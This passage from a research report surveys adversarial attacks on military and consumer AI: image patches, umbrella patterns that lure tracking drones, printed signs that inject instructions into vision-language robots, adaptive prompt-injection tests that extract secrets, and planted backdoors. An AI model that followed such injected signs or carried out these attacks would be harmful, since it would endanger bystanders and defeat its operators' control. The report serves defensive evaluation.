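Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with ordinary models. These are the most robust entries on three standard tests:

| Test | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
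| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network usually scores close to zero under attacks of this strength, so adversarial training has achieved a lot. But on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, attackers can still fool the best model on about a quarter of the images with changes a person would barely notice. With 100 classes, they succeed on more than half.

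Part of the gap in clean accuracy exists because the best ordinary models use better network designs. When Bunzel compared hardened and ordinary models of the same design, hardening lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the test. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

More data and computation have helped, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many networks of different sizes on computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their largest run used 500 million training images and reached robust accuracy of 73.7%, about three points above the previous record. A technique applied after training has since raised the record to 75.3%.

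To see how far this could go, they fitted a formula to the results. With generated pictures of perfect quality, it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on test images, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, roughly what people achieve on the attacked images. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that more hardware will not be enough and that progress will have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

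### Cars seen from above

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with images much closer to a drone's view. They trained a car detector on 780 frames from a camera above a side street and tested it on another 63. The attacker tries to hide a car by placing one patch on its roof. The score is the detector's average confidence for the cars that are really there. Detectors of this kind normally report an object only if the confidence is above 0.50.

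| Detector | No patch | Patch made for the original model | Patch made with knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After ordinary training on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Best result among the rival defences | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| After hardening | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The hardening consists of two changes to the training images. The researchers blacked out everything outside the boxes marking the cars, so that the detector would learn from the cars instead of the street. They also pasted squares of random pixels onto the cars to teach it to ignore patches. Against a patch made with knowledge of the defence, the random squares alone raised the detector's confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. However, the detector began to report many cars that weren't there,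 which would be a serious fault in a weapon. A final round of training that mixed in the original images removed most of these false alarms.

Adversarial training, the method behind the best leaderboard scores, was highly unstable with the few images used in this experiment, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their tables. An army may have the same problem when an enemy introduces a new vehicle, because it will have few pictures of the vehicle at first.

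The team then varied the attack in five ways to look for a stronger one. The best variant reduced the hardened detector's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. A determined attacker can therefore probably still hide many of the cars, although the hardened detector did better against this attack than its rivals did against weaker ones. Hardening also helped in other conditions. In 541 images from a drone moving over a car park, the hardened detector scored 0.71 against patches made with knowledge of the defence, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training. In simulated snow, rain and fog, it scored 0.54 under the same kind of attack. A much smaller detector of five megabytes, more suitable for a cheap drone, scored 0.68 after hardening when tested against a patch made for the large one.

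All of these attacks hide a car, so the experiment doesn't test patches that make a bus look like a tank. There is also little other work to compare it with, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on overhead detection as relatively underexplored.

### Tanks in radar images

Synthetic-aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, so it works at night and through cloud. The standard test set is MSTAR. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes it as a collection of labelled radar images, from two American military research bodies, of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other targets.

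*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on 500 MSTAR radar images of ten types of vehicle. The classifier labelled 90.0% correctly with no attack and none under the strongest gradient attack. Another attack, designed for radar, imitates extra points on the vehicle that reflect the beam. Three such points reduced accuracy to 30.5%. This attack is more worrying in practice than changes to individual pixels, since an enemy might be able to fix reflectors to a real vehicle.

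One defence uses an image generator to produce radar images of the vehicle from ten different angles. The classifier labels each image, and the most common label becomes the final answer. Accuracy was 94.7% with no attack, 94.2% under the strongest gradient attack and 85.6% with three false reflection points. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise instead of new angles, did far worse. With a little noise, its accuracy was zero under the strongest gradient attack, and with more noise, it labelled only 20% of unaltered images correctly.

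A defence that loses only half a point under an attack that ruins the undefended model should raise suspicion. All the attacks in the comparison predate the defence, and none was designed to beat it. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also looked strong until someone adapted an attack to it. The 94.2% is therefore best read as a result against an enemy who doesn't know about the image generator.

Hardened networks tend to be larger, which is a problem on a small satellite or drone. In another, unrelated paper with the short title *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to classifiers for MSTAR and for radar images of ships. They then removed the parts of each network that contributed least to its robustness. The pruned networks were up to 18.3 times smaller, and their robustness stayed within a tolerance set in advance. The researchers measured robustness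 with a single standard attack.

The MSTAR images are also a problem. Every target sits in the middle, surrounded by background clutter, and *SRAW-Attack* (2026) finds that radar classifiers can focus more on the background than on the target. Such a classifier will seem robust to changes in the target because it hardly uses the target. Its score would be a poor guide to how it would perform with the same tank in a different field.

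### Go programs that lose to weak players

Detectors only identify what is in a picture, so researchers have used the board game Go, which computers play far better than any human, to study software that plans and chooses under attack. Go should be an easy case for hardening because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program has trained against an opponent from the beginning, and playing robustly does not require it to play worse in ordinary games.

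Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though that opponent loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it. People can easily learn to avoid this trap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this attack.

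KataGo's developer had already tried one defence, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The hardened program never lost to the original opponent. But when Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against the December 2023 version, one won 65% of games with a variation on the ring attack. Another won 91% with a different attack, which got the program to give away two stones for nothing, although the program searched less deeply in those games. Training that opponent took 6% of the computation used to train the program. The developer then added examples of both attacks to the training, but a new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when the program made 65,536 steps of search before each move.

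The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a new attack and the program then trained against it. The final program beat all the earlier opponents, but the ninth still won 42% of games at the deepest level of search, after training with about a quarter of the program's computation. A new opponent from outside these rounds used less than 5% as much computation and won 81% of games when the program made 512 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%. Hardening and deeper search together largely stopped that opponent, but a drone with half a second to decide might not have time to search that deeply.

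The third defence was to replace the program's neural network with a different type. The new program lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. The difficulty is building that collection, since finding attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The attackers couldn't see the program's weights, but they could query it as often as they liked, which an enemy might not be able to do.

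A more recent experiment with robots had similar results. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested a driving system and a humanoid robot over eight rounds of attack and defence. New attacks beat the previous defences, revised defences restored some of the lost protection, and some failures persisted. Each system went through the eight rounds only once, so the results show that this pattern can occur but not how often.

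### Prompt injection

Many designers test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what a language model reads, with a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this as a step back even from how image researchers tested defences a decade earlier. Defences do much worse in adaptive tests, where the attacks are tailored to the defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one such test in which attacks got past all eight defences, with success rates above 50%, and another in which success rates exceeded 90% against twelve defences.

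*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences to try to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before releasing it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

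Other results are more encouraging. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that handwritten adaptive attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained two small models to resist prompt injection, and six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded about 3% of the time on one and 4% on the other. *APEX* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero on two benchmarks. The last two papers tested their own defences, and the history of image defences suggests treating such results with caution.

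Repeated attempts probably explain part of the difference. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An enemy can make many attempts against a weapon by sending it radio messages.

The most promising defences limit what the model can do after an attacker has fooled it. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive test, found the strongest resistance in two systems that restrict where the details of each action may come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether such systems can withstand a strong attack designed specifically for them. A weapon could apply the same principle by using ordinary code to reject any target outside the permitted area,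 whatever the language model's output. That would limit the damage from a planted instruction, but not if spoofing had given the drone a false position, and it would not protect a bus inside the area.

### Scores that are too high or too low

A successful attack in a digital test is strong evidence that the model is vulnerable, because other researchers can repeat it. When an attack fails, researchers can't tell from the score whether the model is robust or the attack was poor.

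Scores can also be too high because the test permits only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard models against several kinds of change and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Test images are also often too similar to the training images. The 63 test frames in the side-street experiment came from the end of the same video as the 780 training frames, so the main scores don't show how well the detector would work in another town. An average score also counts all mistakes equally, but a detector that is right 95% of the time may make its few mistakes on vehicles whose destruction would be a catastrophe.

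Other features of these tests make models look worse than they are. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. In 727 of them, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Leaving those images out raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The only judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the 79.5% figure is approximate.

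Researchers who test defences by attacking them also make mistakes. The first version of a study attacking the defence "ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that let changes to the input grow to ten times the permitted size, which exaggerated the damage. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but an army that relied on the first version would have thought the defence weaker than it was.

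The standard tests also give the attacker more freedom than an enemy on the ground would have. The attacker can set every pixel of a single still image, whereas a real enemy needs a physical patch that also fools the tracker. Some digital experiments, including the side-street one, simulate changes in size, angle and brightness during patch design, but researchers still have to guess how the printer, the weather and the camera's movement will alter the patch.

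## What attacks on real drones and robots show

An adversarial patch that works on a computer may fail when printed and taken outside. Several research teams have therefore tested their attacks on physical machines, including three drones sold to the public and a small robot car. Unlike a mistake about a single photograph, a small error by a drone can grow, because acting on it changes the drone's position and therefore what its camera sees next.

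### How an umbrella draws a drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. The user draws a box around the person on the screen, and the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a neural network called a tracker searches for the best match to the template and returns a new box with a confidence score. The drone turns to keep the box in the middle of the picture and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

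The drone uses the size of the box to judge distance, which an ordinary camera cannot measure. An object s metres tall and d metres away has a height in the picture, in pixels, of

p = f × s / d

where f depends on the lens and the sensor. If the person walks away, p falls, and the drone follows until p returns to its original value. But p also falls if the tracker puts its box around something smaller than the person. Suppose the drone starts 12 metres from somebody 1.8 metres tall, and the box then shrinks to a part of an umbrella only 0.9 metres tall. The drone flies forward until that part fills as many pixels as the person did, which happens at 6 metres.

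In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, used patterned umbrellas to cause this error. The person the drone is following opens the umbrella and points it at the camera. The team considered attacks at three distances. At nine metres, a net gun can catch the drone. At six, a projector can deceive the paired cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles. At half a metre, the attacker can hit the drone with the umbrella.

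The first physical tests were white-box. The team built a research drone, ran four trackers on it and reported success rates of up to 100%. For safety, a team member carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and continuing until the box had grown back to its original size. The tests used the same place and person as the videos from which the team had developed the patterns.

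Every run ended within nine metres of the umbrella, and all but one ended within six. Some runs had started closer than nine metres, however, so the nine-metre result is weaker than it sounds. The crash results are better evidence. The drone came within half a metre in every run with two of the patterns, on which the box kept shrinking as the drone approached, and in no run with four others. To bring a drone from 12 metres to half a metre, the box has to shrink from the whole person to about 7.5 centimetres of umbrella.

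### Three consumer drones

The team then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within nine metres in six flights and within six metres in three, and it never crashed. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught one with a net gun. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are lighter and follow people from about two metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two, unlike the Mini, do not check the tracker's state.

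Ten flights give only a rough estimate. A drone that fails in six of them could have a true failure rate from about 26% to 88%. But it seems clear that the attack caused the failures, because a plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests.

Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it worked on all three. It includes a shape rather like a standing person, which may be why it transferred to unfamiliar trackers. In digital tests, even this kind of pattern succeeded only 13.1% of the time on average when the team moved it from one tracker to another.

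UC Irvine (2026) announced that the researchers had told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness. Shaoyuan Xie, the lead author, said in the announcement that if it is so easy to "seize control" of such drones, people should reconsider flying them in public or for law enforcement. "Seize control" is rather strong, because the attacker can bring the drone closer, and perhaps catch or break it, but cannot send it somewhere else. Someone trying to escape a stalker's drone could also use the same umbrella.

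### Checking for inconsistencies

A deceived tracker may behave oddly, and several defences look for signs of this. PercepGuard examines the tracker's box over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if it hasn't changed as a box around a pedestrian would. VOGUES runs a second detector and a program that estimates the person's posture, and raises an alarm if the boxes don't match or the posture changes implausibly. Xie and colleagues tested both defences on recorded video. They also adapted their patterns to each defence, for example by making the box keep a human shape. The figures are alarm rates, averaged over four trackers.

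| Defence | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard caught most of the original attacks but almost none of the adapted ones. VOGUES caught about half of the adapted attacks, but it raised the alarm more often for a harmless umbrella. A drone that broke off whenever VOGUES raised an alarm would be easy to stop with an ordinary umbrella. On a battlefield, ponchos and tarpaulins might have the same effect. Even the 3.7% false alarm rate in normal tracking could be a nuisance. If it applies to each frame, a tracker running at 20 frames a second would produce about 44 false alarms a minute, unless the software waited for several alarms in a row.

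VisionGuard, a third defence, monitors the vehicle's motion, on the assumption that an attack will make it move abruptly. In a simulator, it missed the umbrella attack at every alarm threshold the team tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The box the tracker draws around its target changes smoothly from frame to frame, so the drone also approached the umbrella smoothly. The test covered only one attack and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

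Adapting the patterns lowered their digital success rate by about ten percentage points at most, and raised it against one tracker. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences. All three came from research on vehicles that detect many objects, and the team had to rebuild a part of VOGUES that its designers had not released. A version made for drones might do better. The team also didn't try the adapted patterns on the commercial drones, so nobody knows whether they would still work when printed and used against a drone in flight.

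Combining sensors looks more promising, because a direct measurement of distance would contradict the shrinking box. The research drone carried a depth camera, but its control software used only the position and size of the box. Xie and colleagues did not test software that compared the box with the depth reading. An attacker might respond by attacking both sensors. The projector attack works against paired cameras that estimate depth, and the umbrella can bring a drone into the projector's range. Still, the attacker would need more equipment and would have to keep the two false readings consistent.

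Another possible defence is to harden the tracker itself, but Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for trackers of this kind. One existing method cleans each frame by running gradient calculations during flight, but they consider it too slow because a drone that processes frames slowly is more likely to lose its target.

### Printed patches against a hardened detector

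Adversarial patches on car roofs test hardening more directly. Wang and colleagues, whose digital tests on a side street showed large gains, also printed a patch and stuck it on a real car there. They tested the effect of motion blur on toy cars with pull-back motors, since driving fast in a small street would have been dangerous. The scores are again average confidence, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for reporting a car.

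| Condition | Original detector | After ordinary training | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Printing the patch did not weaken the attack much, if at all. The original detector scored 0.14 against the digital patch and only 0.01 against the printed one. The hardened detector did as well on the street as in the digital tests, so its advantage held in physical conditions.

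The hardened detector was weaker on moving cars. With no patch present, hardening lowered its confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, and individual scores varied enough that some cars fell below the threshold. Wang and colleagues suspect that hardening made the detector rely more on how a car looks, and a blurred car looks different from the parked or slow cars in the training images. Hardening an army's detector against patches might therefore make it worse at detecting fast-moving vehicles.

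The printed patch was also the weaker of the two kinds they studied, made without knowledge of the defence. They tested the stronger kind only digitally. The camera was fixed above the street, so the test did not cover flight. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* is also limited, since it tested only one detector, the older YOLOv3, and no defences.

This form of hardening takes place during training and adds no computation in flight. Defences that filter each picture before it reaches the detector do add computation, and small drones have limited computing power. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports that its filter took 0.326 seconds on a powerful laptop and up to 1.384 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, the computer on the Irvine team's research drone. The paper describes this as acceptable for real-time use. It may be acceptable for a fixed camera, but a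 drone keeps moving while the filter runs. The DJI Mini 4 Pro flew towards one umbrella at five metres a second. At that speed, a drone would travel about seven metres in 1.384 seconds, and at 100 km/h it would travel about 38 metres.

### Signs that redirect robots

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text and answers in words. Ordinary software then turns an answer such as "stop" or "turn left" into movement. These models can cope with situations nobody programmed them for, partly because they can read signs. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection with a printed sign, without touching the robot or its software.

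*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested this on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The attacks were black-box, except that the attackers knew the instructions each robot gave its model.

In the first of three main tasks, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a driving system had to decide what to do in street scenes where a wrong move could cause a collision. In the third, a drone had to find a police car, and the attacker put writing on a civilian car so that the drone would follow it instead.

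When the researchers tested GPT-4o on the pictures they had used to develop the signs, it gave the attacker's chosen answer in 81.8% of driving tests and 72.8% of landing tests. For the search task, the paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 95.5%, but its detailed results give about 92% for each model. UC Santa Cruz's own announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives a lower figure of 68.1% for landing. The results below show how often each model gave the attacker's answer on new pictures, with and without the sign.

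| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing (simulated) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Search for a police car (simulated) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving (real photographs, sign added digitally) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

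The signs affected GPT-4o much more than InternVL. InternVL often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised the rate of dangerous answers by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads better.

The last two rows of the table come from tests with a small robot car in a university corridor, where another robot car blocked its way and the correct answer was to stop. The researchers printed their signs, photographed the scene with the car's camera in various positions and lighting, and counted how often the model's answer was to proceed. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. In another test of the landing task, the model's decisions continuously steered a simulated drone. The drone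 always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with one.

The search task matters most for weapons because the attacker made a drone pick out a harmless car as the one it was looking for, whereas most patch experiments try to hide a vehicle. In principle, the same trick could get a civilian bus attacked. Words also worked better than patterns. In the landing task, an adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded only 10% of the time against a third model, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time.

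GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how often newer models would fail. But *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL designed to reason before answering, and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model better at resisting attacks that use text in the scene. Attacks were most successful when the model had to make a judgement or recommend an action, which is what a weapon would use it for.

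### Telling helpful signs from harmful ones

Burbano and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none. Software could filter text from the image, but a driverless car that ignored all writing could not obey a road worker's sign. Software could instead check the model's answer for injected commands. Developers could train models to resist malicious signs, or adapt the certified defences against patches. A robot could require proof that an instruction came from an authorised person, but that works only where everyone who might need to instruct it is known in advance. UC Santa Cruz says the group plans to study ways of authenticating text and of checking instructions against the robot's mission.

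Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested a filter that removes all visible instructions. With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success of misleading instructions to zero, but it also stopped the model from using helpful ones, such as a notice forbidding changes to a copyrighted picture.

Their own method calls a model three times. The first call lists all the writing and symbols in the picture. The second judges whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to divert the system from its task. The third uses that judgment to plan the action, either following the writing or ignoring it. Across seven kinds of injected text, misleading instructions succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, and the system followed between 81% and 100% of the helpful ones.

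They also found that a low attack rate can mean that a model ignores its surroundings. In one set of tests, GPT-5 without the defence followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. With the defence, it followed 97% of the helpful ones and still none of the misleading ones.

These scores come mainly from picture-editing tasks, so they are weak evidence about drones. The tests closer to robotics each covered a single case. In one, the team repeated the landing attack from *CHAI*. The undefended model chose the crowded roof, while the defended system compared the sign with the people visible on the roof and landed elsewhere. In another, a real robot arm with the defence heeded a handwritten note about wet paint that the undefended version had ignored.

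Three calls in a row take about three times as long as one, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for driving. The defence was also much weaker against faint changes to every pixel, made by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. These attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, though they are harder to carry out on a robot than on an image file. Chang and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to the judging step, but argue that having to deceive two stages makes this harder.

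Judging signs would be even harder in war. A weapon that ignored all writing would disregard the word "ambulance" on a roof, while one that trusted the word could be fooled by an enemy who painted it on an armoured vehicle. The landing system could check the sign against the people in the picture, but a weapon's camera often cannot see inside a vehicle.

### From consumer drones to weapons

None of these trials tested a defended drone in flight against an attack designed to beat its defence, so an army can learn more from them about attacks than about defences. Some of the attacks would also be less useful against weapons. Drawing a drone closer would achieve nothing if it is meant to dive at its target. A reconnaissance drone that follows people from a distance and reports their position would be more vulnerable. For a weapon, the worrying result is that a printed pattern can control where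 the tracker puts its box. A pattern that moved the box onto a neighbouring car would be far more dangerous than one that shrank it, but the umbrella experiments did not test that.

Consumer drones usually follow people from no more than about 20 metres. The umbrella patterns worked at that distance, and some worked at 30 or 40 metres when the researchers filmed them with a good smartphone camera. Xie and colleagues contrast these distances with the range of a police drone whose zoom camera can read a number plate from about 250 metres and follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres. Distance alone may not protect such a drone, since a zoom lens also magnifies the pattern. But the person on the ground has to know where the drone is to point the umbrella at it. In simulations, the attack stayed equally strong when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but was much weaker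 by 30 degrees. Few people could aim that well at a drone several kilometres away, though a patch or a sign on a roof doesn't need to be aimed.

All the physical tests used ordinary cameras. A heat camera responds mainly to differences in temperature and material, so it might hardly register a printed pattern or word. A weapon with both kinds of camera could compare their images, which might expose a printed patch, but at night it might have to rely on the heat camera alone. An enemy could try to make patterns that show up in heat, but these experiments did not test how well that would work.

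Speed could help either the attacker or the defender. A fast drone gives an attacker less time to react, and blur may spoil a pattern, although the printed patch still worked on the moving toy cars. Speed also leaves the defender fewer frames to compare and less time to run a slow filter or call a model three times. The commercial drones in the umbrella tests were following someone on foot, which is much slower than attacking a moving vehicle.

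Armies can also keep their software secret, whereas the researchers could buy the drones and test them as often as they liked. Secrecy did help the commercial drones, since all but one of the umbrella patterns failed against them, but an enemy needs only one that works. The attackers in *CHAI* needed only to query the vision-language model and know its instructions, so if an army builds its weapon on a public model, only the instructions remain secret.

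## How armed forces test their AI against attack

Armies seldom let outside researchers test attacks on their weapons, and much of what is public about military testing comes from four American research programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, set up three of them: HACMS for ordinary software, GARD for deceptive inputs and SABER for attacks in the field. IARPA, its equivalent for the intelligence agencies, set up TrojAI to look for backdoors.

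### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

HACMS, short for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, began with a red team of professional hackers attacking a small quadcopter built from commercial parts and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team found several easy ways into the quadcopter and broke into the helicopter within an hour. Klein, Andronick and colleagues add in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

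The researchers then rebuilt the software around seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program can use. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and a computer-checked proof shows that the code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. Further proofs show that no program can read or change another's data without permission.

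Each aircraft has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground. The researchers divided the mission computer's software into compartments. On the quadcopter, only one compartment could pass orders to the flight computer, and it checked that each message came from the ground station. The camera software ran on ordinary Linux, and the designers expected it to have flaws, so they put it in its own compartment.

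Much of the software was not fully proven correct. The researchers wrote many of the critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors but can't guarantee that a program does the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the designers accepted because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

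According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed to break in, even though it had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera software, as if a break-in had already succeeded, and the team still couldn't get out of the compartment that software ran in. In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight over Arizona, with people on board. They used rogue camera software to try to change the helicopter's route, and a USB device to try to spread a virus through the mission computer. Neither attack affected the safe operation of the aircraft.

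DARPA slightly overstates the result when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, they don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. But the red team knew everything about the system and found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts, which is unusually good evidence that those parts were secure. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, so an army could probably harden aircraft it already owns in the same way.

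The researchers excluded two kinds of attack from the start. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, so the researchers required only that the aircraft follow a planned routine when it loses contact. They also assumed that every order from an authorised user is legitimate. An enemy who steals that user's identity can therefore do anything the user can, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another attack that threatens the HACMS approach when a defender relies on it alone.

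### Why the method stops at the camera

HACMS protects strongly against takeover through software, but very little against deception. Its designers enforced a rule on the quadcopter that untrusted software, including the camera's, must not influence how the aircraft flies. An autonomous weapon has to break that rule, because it flies towards whatever its camera software identifies as a target.

The helicopter was a closer match, since its camera helped with navigation. Klein and colleagues write that an attacker who took over the camera compartment could at worst send false data to the mission software, which therefore had to check what it received. Some checks are easy, such as rejecting a route that leaves the permitted area. But if the camera software reports a tank with a score of 0.93, the mission software can't check the report without another way of recognising tanks.

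An attacker can use an adversarial patch without breaking into the system. The microkernel can guarantee that nobody alters the detector's bounding box on its way to the flight computer, but not that the box is around a tank rather than a bus.

### GARD and the search for general defences

DARPA started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and better ways of testing them.

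DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's products, which include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of standard attacks and defences for people who build models, and Armory, a testbed for people who evaluate them. Armory lets testers change the details of a scenario to see whether a defence still works (DARPA, 2021). The programme also produced a public set of images for testing physical patches and a collection of sample defences on which researchers can practise their attacks.

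DARPA passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office and was due to end the programme in 2024. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical patches, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That means they compared well with other defences, but even the best defences often fail on the standard benchmarks. DARPA's summary gives no figure for how well any military system resisted attack after GARD's work.

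Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, was more modest in a podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, describing a game of cat and mouse in which no single defence was likely to remain perfect. Draper hoped that developers everywhere would use the same toolbox, so that a new defence could reach them all quickly. That might work for cars and phones, but an army would have to test each update before putting it into a weapon, and its enemies can download the same toolbox and practise on it.

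A defence sometimes works against attacks it was not designed for. Wang and colleagues hardened a car detector by training it with random squares pasted onto the cars. They also tested it against patches placed around a car instead of on its roof. The detector's average confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for rival defences. However, the attackers had made these patches without knowledge of the defence, and such patches are practical only for parked cars.

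### Looking for backdoors

TrojAI dealt with models that someone had corrupted before delivery. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* gives a military example, in which an attacker could train a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests. The organisers trained many models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams submitted programs that examined each model and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor. The organisers ran these programs on models hidden from the teams, so the teams couldn't look up the answers.

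Two methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model. It is fast, but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the attacker's goal:

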